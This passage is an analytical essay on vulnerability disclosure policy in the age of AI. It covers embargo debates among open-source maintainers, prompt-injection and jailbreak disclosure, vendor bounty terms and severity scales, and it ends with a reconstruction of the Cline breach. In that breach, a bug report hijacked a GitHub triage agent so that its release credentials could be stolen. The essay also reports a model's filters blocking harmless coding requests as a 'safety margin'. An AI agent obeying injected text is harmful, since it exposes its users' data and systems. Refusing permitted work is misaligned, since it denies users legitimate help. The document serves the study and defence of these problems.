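These findings affect Rescorla's formula in opposite ways. He had cited an estimate that a flaw known only to attackers stays secret for about a month, but these attacks went unnoticed for most of a year, which makes private exploitation more harmful than he had reason to think. The attacks usually reached few computers, which reduces the harm, though counting computers may understate the damage because attackers with a secret exploit tend to pick valuable targets. Stuxnet, which attacked industrial control systems, used one of the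 18 flaws, and another threat had exploited that flaw for more than two years before it was disclosed.

### What caused the rise

The increase can't all be attributed to publication, because attacks can lead to disclosure as well as follow from it. Someone soon notices and reports an attack that is spreading fast, whereas a quiet attack on a few companies may go unnoticed for years. When a fast-spreading attack prompts the disclosure, the number of attacks would have risen even without an announcement.

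Around the time a flaw is disclosed, the vendor may also release a fix that attackers can study, antivirus companies start to recognise the malicious files, and criminals who were using the flaw quietly have less reason to hold back. A comparison of attacks before and after disclosure measures the combined effect of disclosure and these other changes, so it can't show how many attacks a less detailed announcement would have prevented.

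The study probably also undercounts early attacks. It could detect a secret attack only if antivirus software later recognised the same file. Symantec's analysts knew of about eight zero-day flaws a year that the method missed, some because they were used against websites or in narrowly targeted attacks. Attackers had already exploited all 18 flaws in the study, so it offers little evidence about flaws that only an honest researcher knows about.

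I would need a comparison of similar flaws, some with published exploits and some without, to separate these causes.

 

Even that comparison could mislead, because people tend to write exploits for the flaws that are easiest or most rewarding to use, and those flaws would attract more attacks anyway. Nobody is likely to choose at random which exploits to publish, so the next best evidence comes from tracking individual flaws to see whether attacks jump when the exploit code is published rather than when the flaw is described.

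Some older work points that way. Browne and colleagues, whom Rescorla cites, found relatively few break-ins while only a description of a flaw was available, and far more once there were tools to exploit it. This supports Culp's worry about novices, who can run a tool but couldn't write one. It also suggests that publishing a tool that automates the attack, level five on the scale of detail, can do much more harm than publishing a description. Browne and colleagues also found that the total number of exploits grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. On that pattern, half of the first year's attacks would come in the first three months, so a user who installs a fix after six months would miss most of its benefit.

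A recent case also fits, though one case can't settle much. Vendors patched a Linux flaw called Copy Fail in April 2026. The US government listed it as exploited on 1 May, days after a public exploit appeared, according to DeepStrike, a security-testing company. But officials list a flaw only once they have enough evidence, so the first attack may have come earlier.

### Langflow

Langflow is a popular open-source tool for building AI agents. On 17 March 2026, a serious flaw became public that let anyone who could reach a vulnerable Langflow server run their own code on it without logging in. The security company Sysdig had set up honeypots, which are decoy systems that record attacks. The first attempt to exploit the flaw on them came within 20 hours, and an attacker stole data from one just under 25 hours after the flaw became public, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability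 exploited within 20 hours* (2026).

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported that CISA, the US cyber-security agency, added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and set a deadline of 8 April for fixing it. The deadline fell 22 days after disclosure, but attackers had exploited the flaw in less than a day. CISA had added an earlier Langflow flaw to the same list in May 2025.

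The announcement probably prompted these attacks, given their timing, although someone may have known about the flaw earlier without attacking Sysdig's decoys. The decoys show how fast attackers moved, but not how many real servers they broke into or whether a vaguer announcement would have slowed them down.

Langflow's flaw was also an ordinary mistake in the software around an agent. Attackers didn't have to trick a model with hidden text, and a programmer can fix such a mistake completely. The flaw is a good example of how quickly attackers now use a published flaw, but it is weak evidence of what happens when someone publishes a prompt injection.

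Attackers often don't wait for publication. Google's threat researchers counted 90 zero-day flaws under attack in 2025, 15% more than in 2024, according to Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. The security company also reports that the average time to exploit has become negative, so attacks now tend to start before defenders can act. That average covers only exploited flaws, and a few long-running secret attacks can lower it considerably. Still, secrecy offers less protection if attackers already have the flaw, and defenders have less time to respond after publication if attackers can use a new flaw within a day.

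### Flaws that may already be public

In spring 2026, open-source maintainers began to ask whether embargoes still made sense. Language models had become good at finding flaws, and researchers were sending in far more reports than maintainers could easily handle. On 28 April, Stanley (2026) told the oss-security mailing list, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, that he was tempted to assume anyone could easily find a flaw that a model had found. If so, there would be little point in keeping it under embargo.

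Jacob Bachmeyer agreed the same day. He argued that a model will give a similar answer to anyone who asks a similar question, so "LLM-discovered vulnerabilities should be considered already publicly known". In a later message he pointed out that maintainers hear only from the honest people who used the same tool, who send duplicate reports, and not from criminals, who attack without reporting anything.

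Others in the discussion had seen such duplicates. Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, said that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws within the embargo period. Greg KH, a Linux kernel developer, saw duplicates arrive within the few days it took to get a fix accepted. Bagnall estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once.

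A third is far above the near-zero chance that Rescorla's critics complained about. The figure is one developer's rough impression, and it could be too low, since attackers don't report the flaws they find, or too high as a guide to other software, since researchers may concentrate on well-known projects. Rescorla's p is the chance that somebody will find the same flaw at any point in a program's life. The duplicates at Samba arrived within a much shorter time, so p is presumably higher than a third. If it were one third, his formula would favour disclosure only if private attacks did more than twice as much damage as public ones.

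The formula also compares reporting a flaw with never mentioning it. Maintainers who already have a report choose instead between working on the fix privately and working on it in public. In the invented example, 150 attacks succeeded during a 90-day embargo with 100 attacks a month. If working in public produced a fix within a week, only about 125 attacks would succeed before the fix, even at 1,000 attacks a month. If criminals found the flaw during the embargo and attacks rose to 400 a month, 600 would succeed over the 90 days.

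Some maintainers already handle security bugs differently. Tarreau, a developer who helps handle kernel security reports, wrote that embargoes now harm security because they leave users exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He releases fixes immediately, after removing unnecessary details from their descriptions. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, proposed on 6 May treating any security bug found by AI as public, and Tarreau replied that this would help the kernel's private security list a lot. Less than two weeks later, Torvalds announced new documentation on the subject. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) reports that he warned people who find a bug with AI that someone else has probably found it too.

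The Linux kernel's documentation on security bugs now tells people who find a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers often report such bugs to the security team on the same day. The exception is the reproducer, the code or steps that trigger the bug. Reporters should mention that they have one, but send it privately and only if a maintainer asks. The kernel developers separate two decisions that full disclosure combined: whether to reveal a flaw and whether to hand out a way to exploit it. This is sensible, but it may not hold attackers back for long because, as the documentation notes, AI tools can often produce reproducers themselves.

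Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, pointed to similar views outside Linux, among the maintainers of three programs that run the internet's address system.

### The case for keeping some embargoes

Bagnall, who supplied the estimate for Samba, also gave a good reason to keep coordinating. Like Project Zero, he thought that language models make it easier to work out an exploit from a fix or an announcement. If one Linux distributor releases a fix on Monday and another on Friday, attackers can study the first fix and attack the second distributor's users until Friday. Bagnall therefore thought simultaneous fixes had become more important, at least against opportunistic attackers with little skill. A short embargo would be enough to coordinate the releases. For bugs that are not yet public, the kernel's rules already limit the delay to seven days after the release process starts, or 14 in exceptional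 cases.

Quiet fixes also have a drawback. Yves-Alexis Perez objected to Tarreau's practice because people who build products from open-source code can't examine every change to every project, so they miss some security fixes that nobody points out. Greg KH replied that a European law will require projects to report their security fixes, though he said that was about 18 months away. Attackers can use a language model to examine every change, so a vague description may hide a fix from defenders more effectively than from attackers.

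Stanley had also worried that AI services might learn about an embargoed flaw from a maintainer's questions and reveal it to somebody else. Colleagues told him that some business contracts forbid providers to use customers' data this way, and that new data took about six months to reach a public model. His projects limit embargoes to 90 days, so the flaw would already be public by then. Stanley was not entirely convinced that providers would keep their promises or remain that slow. The duplicates are a more immediate problem, and they can occur without a leak when two people use similar tools on the same code.

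Another colleague disputed that such flaws were easy to find. The colleague argued that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying someone else could find a flaw with one only means that anyone can find anything with enough time and money. Tarreau thought an attacker could eventually find the flaws by running a small model repeatedly, since larger models mainly find things faster. The maintainers' experience supports Tarreau's view for the popular projects they work on, but nobody in the discussion offered comparable evidence for obscure ones.

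The strongest objection to public handling came from ROI AI, a company that reports flaws found with AI and so had an interest in the outcome. It argued that public reports help attackers and put maintainers under more time pressure. Bachmeyer suspected that he was arguing with a machine built to promote a product. ROI AI also disputed the number of duplicates, saying it had reported a dozen issues to OpenStack, the cloud software project for which Stanley coordinates security, and that nobody had called any of them invalid or duplicate. A dozen reports from one company don't outweigh what several maintainers had seen. After OpenStack made one serious report public, ROI AI wrote that it would not have reported the flaw had it known this would happen. That threat is worth taking seriously, because maintainers will learn about fewer flaws if finders who dislike public handling stop reporting.

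Stanley favored public handling more because of workload than because of attackers. His team was handling so many private reports that people were accidentally breaking embargoes before fixes were ready. Developers were using public AI services to keep up, even on flaws that were supposed to be secret. Making a report public at once would let many more people help. When an embargo leaks early, the fix arrives later than it would have with public handling, and the flaw becomes known anyway.

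More repair capacity would help whether or not maintainers keep embargoes. Melissa Hathaway called for faster repairs, large-scale coordination of fixes and investment in automated repair, in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026). In the harm model, these measures would make users safe sooner without giving attackers anything new. A reader of the same post suggested revisiting Swire's criteria in light of AI. Under those criteria, a flaw that anyone can find with a common tool is close to the public domain, where secrecy gives little protection. A working exploit for it may still save an unskilled attacker some effort.

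How quickly users install fixes may matter more than who found the flaw. Bagnall noted that some engineers at his company seem to spend all their time planning OpenStack upgrades, while their own workstations update smaller programs automatically. An early public fix suits the workstations, but a cloud operator who needs weeks to upgrade would benefit from advance warning. He doubted that all these projects should follow the same process, and wrote that Samba was continuing "to muddle along more or less as before".

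## Why flaws in agents fit the disclosure process badly

Coordinated disclosure works best when one company can fix a flaw, the fix is complete, and attackers don't yet know about the flaw. The maintainers who argued about embargoes in spring 2026 mainly doubted the last condition. Prompt injection often meets none of the three. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2022 that flaws in machine learning often differ fundamentally from other software flaws. But an agent is partly ordinary software, and coordinated disclosure still suits its ordinary bugs.

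### Bugs that a programmer can fix

The Langflow flaw that attackers exploited within a day was a coding mistake that a programmer could fix. A private report and a deadline still make sense for a bug like this, and the main dispute is over how long the deadline should be. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days after Project Zero announced "Full 90", shortens the time the company gives other software makers to fix the bugs it finds. From 1 January 2027 they will have 30 days for the more serious bugs and 45 for the rest, down from 90. Anthropic explains that the old period was based on the assumptions that fixes would move at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug.

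After a fix comes out, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, a delay that Project Zero has abandoned. It will also negotiate more time for flaws whose fix requires changing a shared specification. A design weakness in MCP would presumably qualify, since every server and client follows the same standard. These rules cover bugs that Anthropic reports to others, so they don't apply when somebody reports a flaw in Claude.

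Some flaws combine an ordinary software bug with prompt injection. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, mention one in Cursor, an AI code editor, that let an attacker use a prompt injection to run code through the agent. Cursor patched it. Such a patch can stop an injection from leading to code execution without making the model any harder to fool. A researcher can report the path to code execution in the usual way, and the vendor can fix it completely.

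### Who can act on a report

Suppose a small company sells a travel assistant that runs on a large developer's model and reads hotel reviews through an MCP server that someone else maintains. A researcher discovers that a planted review can make the assistant cancel a booking. The travel company could require the user's approval for cancellations. The model's developer could train its next model to resist more such instructions, and the server's maintainer could label reviews as untrusted text. The review site could delete the review. Any of these would help, but only requiring approval reliably stops the cancellation, and only if the user reads what they are approving.

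The researcher may not even know which model the assistant uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to its developer or tell researchers where to send them. They found that 48% of model developers mentioned AI flaws in their disclosure policies, compared with 17% of other AI companies. A researcher who writes to the small company may therefore get no useful answer, even though that company chose the assistant's permissions.

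An attack on one model often works on others. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) says that many researchers report nothing or tell only one developer. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Nobody can repair every copy of an openly downloadable model. A developer can release a better version, but the old one still works for anyone who has it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts "patchability" among the things to consider before publishing a weakness. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested eight such models against known jailbreaks, and unsafe responses rose from 11% to 19%. The paper also points out that a benchmark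 compares whole systems rather than reporting a single defect, so it has no particular repair to wait for.

### Bargury's case for sharing injections

In April 2025 the security researcher Michael Bargury argued against reporting every successful prompt injection privately. His essay, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, is based on the claim that nobody can fix prompt injection. If a vendor blocks one injection, researchers find another that works, often the same day. Calling the flaw "fixed" then harms customers, who become less careful even though their agent is about as exposed as before.

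Bargury describes the risk as a design choice. An attacker who takes control of an agent can make it do anything it could do for its user, so a vendor that makes an agent more powerful also makes it more dangerous. He thinks organisations can't judge that trade-off without vivid examples of what could go wrong, and that vendors won't hold back risky features without public scrutiny.

Bargury would therefore treat injections like malware. Researchers who find a new virus share it as soon as possible, usually as a hash, a short fingerprint that lets security software recognise the file. They don't report it privately to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system. He would keep private reports for mistakes in an agent's architecture that the vendor may not know it has made and could correct, such as letting the agent email strangers without asking the user.

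Prompt injections are harder to share safely than malware. A hash identifies a malware file without revealing how to build one, but it matches only an exact copy. Changing a single word of an injection changes its hash, so researchers who want to share something useful may have to share the text itself, which any reader can try. Malware samples also tend to come from attacks under way, so criminals already have them, whereas an injection that a researcher wrote for a test may be new to every attacker.

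His argument about informed choice is stronger. Under the simple model of harm, publishing a flaw without a fix helps only if people reduce their exposure, and users of agents often can. A company that has seen an agent leak a mailbox can refuse to connect its own mailboxes. But it could learn of the risk from a description of the attack or a recorded demonstration, without the text that caused the leak.

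### The case for embargoes

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) want a disclosure process much closer to the traditional one. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety organisation, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They write about jailbreaks, especially universal ones, which break a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Under their proposal, researchers would report a jailbreak privately, give the developer a limited embargo to fix it, and then be free to discuss their work in general terms.

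An embargo of this kind only works if a fix is coming. Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because jailbreaks take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and say that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If so, the embargo can end once the developer has blocked that class, even if other classes still work.

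Tests of recent models support them up to a point, since developers that put in more effort evidently make models that are harder to break. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the security company 0DIN found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Claude Fable 5. The last number is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished. In July 2026 FAR.AI tried to get four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, but an attacker could break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300.

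But they don't stay ahead for long. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that by January 2026 more than 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's defences had produced no universal jailbreak. In February the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test.

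The most recent figures, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, put the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts on Astra were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 50 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban a user who keeps trying. Still, fixing a jailbreak usually only makes successful attacks rarer or harder.

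### What the two sides disagree about

Bargury writes mainly about prompt injection, so he could accept most of this evidence. His argument about informed choice hardly applies to jailbreaks, because their potential victims usually have no setting to change. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry about a working jailbreak spreading on social media before the developer can respond, and they say little about users who need a warning to protect themselves.

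Their real disagreement is over whether an imperfect defence justifies some secrecy. Bargury is right that blocking a single text achieves little. But in Gray Swan's indirect-injection contest, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant one, so developers can apparently do a lot about injections too. Thousands of examples may help them train a more resistant model, even if no single example produces a fix.

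Blocking a whole class of attacks is probably harder for injections than for weapons-related jailbreaks. Few people have a good reason to ask how to make nerve gas, so a filter can refuse the subject almost entirely. An injection may contain an instruction to send an email or open a file, which the agent's user also requests many times a day. The filter has to identify who gave the instruction, and a cautious filter will soon block so many legitimate requests that the agent becomes useless.

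Cyber-security jailbreaks have a similar problem, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model after reports that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, found that the supposed jailbreak essentially involved asking the model to fix code. Willison (2026) relays her view that this is absurd, since coding models are supposed to fix security bugs. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic acknowledged that its filters also blocked some harmless requests as a "safety margin", which it had made larger than for earlier models.

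Vendors also struggle to tell whether a defence has worked. After an ordinary patch, the finder can run the proof of concept again and usually get a clear answer. But an injection that fails ten times may succeed on the eleventh. Piao and colleagues found five vendors that exclude certain AI flaws because researchers can't reproduce them reliably. That rule makes sense for ordinary bugs, but it would exclude an attack that works one time in twenty, which is often enough for someone who can send a thousand emails.

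### How long an injection stays secret

Anthropic's observation that models increasingly find the same bugs concerns software flaws, but injections may also be hard to keep secret. They are written in ordinary language, and the main classes are already public. 0DIN used 11 old jailbreaks against Fable 5, and they worked on the day of its release. An attacker can try a whole collection of old attacks on each new model, so keeping one more example private may not protect the model much.

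Secrecy should last longer for a method that takes months of specialist work to develop, and such a method may do more damage when it gets out. A single embargo period for all attacks on models would therefore be too long for a simple injection and perhaps too short for an automated method that breaks several developers' models. One compromise that could work is that of the Linux kernel developers, who reveal a flaw but keep the means of triggering it private. A researcher could announce at once that a certain agent leaks email, but send the text of the injection only to the vendor.

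### What AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues examined how AI companies handle such reports. They took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for a disclosure policy on each company's website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no channel for reporting flaws at 96 companies (36%). Another seven had a policy but refused all reports about AI. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws, including those that mentioned them only to exclude them.

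The largest group, 115 companies, had a way to report flaws but no rules specific to AI. These companies may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which was in this group, patched the flaw that an injection could exploit. But a researcher has to guess what a vendor will accept, and may spend weeks on something the vendor doesn't consider a flaw.

For the 48 policies that did mention AI, the researchers counted how often each kind of flaw was in or out of scope.

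| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the vendor's model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up answers | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. Vendors readily accept flaws defined by their effect, such as a stranger reading a customer's data, and are less consistent about flaws defined by the technique. The same attack on an agent could fit either description, so a researcher who shows that a planted email exposes private files will probably do better to report the exposed files than "a prompt injection".

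Several vendors justified their exclusions by saying that a fix was impossible or impractical. OpenAI described model security issues as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google noted that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing it fully might be infeasible. Piao and colleagues observe that these companies appear to be selling products they admit they can never fully fix. Bargury makes a similar complaint, but he uses it to argue for publishing the reports that the vendors don't want.

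The study covers companies' written policies up to August 2025 and couldn't examine private programmes or internal testing. Policies also change quickly. The study found 205 AI-related changes since 2018, and one company, Nubank, called its exclusion temporary.

### Reporting programmes and their conditions

In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute suggested principles for developers running programmes for people who get past a model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* presents the approach as an adaptation of ordinary vulnerability disclosure. Professional Security notes that the principles cover both bounty and disclosure programmes, and draw on the institute's experience of judging Gray Swan's agent challenge.

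According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies want a programme to define clearly what counts as success. They also want the developer to deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. They left open how public such programmes should be, which has since become the main dispute.

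Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared what the largest developers offered in August 2026. The "weapons" in the table are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Developer and subject | Where a jailbreak report goes | Conditions or problems |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | A bounty for researchers it accepts | Non-disclosure agreement, even for jailbreaks it has fixed |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks using Fable 5 | An unpaid programme open to anyone | No agreement; finders may publish after coordinating the timing, and may tell other developers |
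| OpenAI, weapons | A bounty for researchers it accepts | Non-disclosure agreement covering prompts, outputs, findings and messages |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No place to explain the method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | Only an automatic reply to a serious report |
| Meta | Outside its disclosure programme | No route described |

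Barton-Cooper himself made the report to SpaceXAI in October 2025, sending a universal jailbreak and redacted evidence that the company's model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He and Gleave suspect that some developers avoid acknowledging such reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. Having too few staff to answer reports would explain the silence equally well.

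Non-disclosure agreements have a legitimate purpose, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the developer can respond, criminals may use it. Some secrecy may also be justified after a fix, because instructions for a weapon remain dangerous even after the model stops giving them, and the same jailbreak might still work on downloadable models that nobody can patch.

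But the agreements restrict much more than that. Anthropic's weapons-related bounty forbids participants to discuss "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" elsewhere without its consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether participants in either company's bounty may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. They propose letting researchers warn other developers, inform governments, and describe their findings publicly in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. Full prompts and harmful outputs would stay private. A researcher could then publish at levels one and two on the scale of detail, but not at level four.

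Anthropic's cyber programme suggests that a developer can manage without such a broad agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to the pressure on Anthropic to show the US government a credible process after the suspension of Fable 5. They want the same terms for weapons and other subjects. The case for openness is somewhat weaker there because a leaked method could do more harm, but that doesn't justify barring a researcher from telling a second developer.

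OpenAI has since increased its payments. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported on 3 November that exceptional critical findings now qualify for the top amount. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, added that the company was planning a security sprint with outside researchers. Higher payments may bring in more reports, but if researchers must promise silence in return, other developers and the public learn no more than before.

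### Measuring severity

When a finder and a vendor disagree about an embargo, they often disagree about how serious the flaw is. Developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by rules they don't publish. They have a reason to grade low because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish its rules in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and ideally to let an independent expert hear appeals.

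Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces one attempt to 30 June 2026, when Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5 and proposed an industry-wide way of scoring jailbreaks. Anthropic's early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The score adds up four ratings:

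- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores CJS-0, regardless of its other ratings. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbroken model would have been dangerous if it had found Log4Shell before anyone else, but finding it today doesn't help attackers because scanners already detect it.

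The last rating, ease of discovery, can be zero for a technique that a trusted finder keeps confidential, but a technique that is already public gets the full score. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity without any change in the model. Assessors may also raise the total, but never lower it, if the developer has no way to address the jailbreak soon. A developer could cite either rule when asking a researcher to stay quiet for longer, which makes it more important that someone else can check the score.

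The scale would work badly for many attacks on agents, because Anthropic designed it for people using a model to carry out cyberattacks. Suppose a planted email makes an assistant send a stranger the user's tax return. The attacker hasn't gained hacking expertise from the model, so the attack would probably score zero on the first rating and count as merely informational. An injection's severity depends mostly on the agent's permissions, which the model's developer may not know. In 2025 the two British agencies asked how to judge a weakness without knowing where the model is in use.

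CNAS suggests a scale that partly addresses this, because it distinguishes jailbreaks that work only in a single exchange from those that also work during an agent's long tasks. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed another scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws. The Forum's scale, much like Anthropic's draft, covers what attackers gain, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use.

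### A clearing house for reports

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports year-round. It would check who submitted each report, grade it by a common standard, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund supported by the developers, and release statistics on how long each developer took to fix its models. The proposal is modelled on CERT's coordination centre, which has handled software flaws since 1988. Administrators in the 1990s complained that CERT was slow and secretive, so the AI version would need firm deadlines to avoid the same criticism.

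CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal testing body, and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other companies' models and authorise publication. The government could then base its response on evidence, which CNAS thinks the government lacked when it restricted Fable 5. But that restriction also gives developers a reason to fear the government receiving reports, since a single one could get their product taken off the market. Foreign researchers may not want to give a working attack to an agency that also spies on other countries. An independent clearing house would probably receive reports from more people, though it would have less power to make a developer act.

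A small part of the clearing house already exists. In July 2026 Zhu and colleagues launched FLARE-AI, an open-source system in which a researcher fills in one form and chooses which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it. Six fields are compulsory, and the form can expand to 30 when the case requires it. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It also studied 12 existing reporting systems and found that they asked for different information and used incompatible categories. At its launch FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and it can't oblige anyone to respond.

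A clearing house is easier to imagine for jailbreaks than for prompt injections. A jailbreak might affect a dozen model developers, who could all keep it secret for a month. An injection that works through a popular model could affect every company that has built an agent on it, including thousands of small ones with no security staff. If the clearing house told them all, the attack would probably leak. If it told only the model's developer, the companies that set the agents' permissions wouldn't know to change them.

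## What happened after attacks on agents were published

Researchers have published many attacks on agents, but hardly anyone has recorded what other people then did with them. The most complete record concerns Cline, an AI coding tool. In that case, the trouble started before the researcher intended to publish. The other evidence is indirect and comes from advertisements on criminal forums, interviews with former militants and scans of the web for planted instructions.

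### The Cline breach

Cline is an open-source agent that writes and edits code. On 21 December 2025, soon after celebrating five million installations, its makers added a second agent to respond to bug reports on the project's GitHub page. This agent used Anthropic's Claude to read each new report and write a first reply. It had permission to run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could send it text by filing a report.

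Within days, the security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that an attacker could take over the agent through the wording of a bug report. The attacker could then work towards stealing the credentials Cline used to publish new versions, and send malware to everyone whose copy updated automatically. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) lists his attempts to warn the company, which got him only a ticket number. On 1 January 2026 he sent a private report through GitHub and an email to Cline's security contact. He wrote to a developer on 8 January and to the chief executive on 18 January, then sent a last email on 7 February.

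Khan had tested the attack on a copy of Cline's project to avoid touching the real one, but the copy was public. Michael Bargury, who wants researchers to share injections the way they share malware samples, later reconstructed events from an archive of GitHub activity in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). He reports that Khan's test messages were visible to anyone from 2 January, and that a stranger began trying similar techniques 24 days later. Late on 27 January, US Eastern time, the stranger filed a bug report with Cline itself that used Khan's trick and the same made-up name for a software tool. About five minutes later, the stranger closed the report and retitled it "user error".

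Khan regularly checked Cline's public build records and found signs that somebody had tampered with its nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. On 9 February, 39 days after his first report, Cline still had not fixed the flaw, and he published his findings. They included the text of a working injection, which is level four on the scale of detail. Within 30 minutes, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company had removed the vulnerable agent and begun replacing its credentials.

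Cline's staff deleted the wrong token for the package registry npm, leaving a working one in place. The management page they checked afterwards showed no active tokens, so they thought they had finished. On 10 February somebody emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to hold Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline told him the next day that it had replaced everything. On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed up for about eight hours.

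The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant, on users' computers without asking. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads (The Hacker News, 2026). Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the release didn't start its background service. Cline found no evidence that the intruder had exposed users' data, according to the AI Incident Database. However, whoever held the token could have sent those users malware just as easily.

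### What the dates show

Khan's disclosure of a flaw in Cline's AI agent on 9 February probably did not enable the attack on 17 February. Cline had already removed the agent by then, and the intruder used a token that was most likely stolen before Khan published. Some accounts make the disclosure look responsible. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), for example, describes an unknown person exploiting the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. Bargury, too, asked "Is this full disclosure gone wrong?" before he started investigating.

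The intruder's identity is still unknown. Bargury is highly confident that the stranger from late January also made the February release, while Khan only presumes so. Bargury thinks the stranger was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the same account had attacked a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters, and because the release did so little. If so, the demonstration went far beyond what any bug bounty would allow.

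Through his testing, Khan in effect published a working attack on a live product on 2 January, unintentionally and without the warning to users that a deliberate publication would have included. He could presumably have tested it just as well on a private copy of the project. He also suspects that the intruder used a tool he had released earlier, which automates one stage of the attack. Another company, Aikido Security, had already publicly described the same kind of mistake, so an attacker might have found Cline's mistake without his help, but the matching tool name makes copying much more likely.

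Cline's silence was the more harmful mistake. It had Khan's report for almost four weeks before the stranger attacked, and once it responded, it removed the agent in half an hour. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable". The case closely fits Schneier's argument that vendors fix flaws only when researchers publish them, but Cline is one small company, and many vendors do read the security reports they receive.

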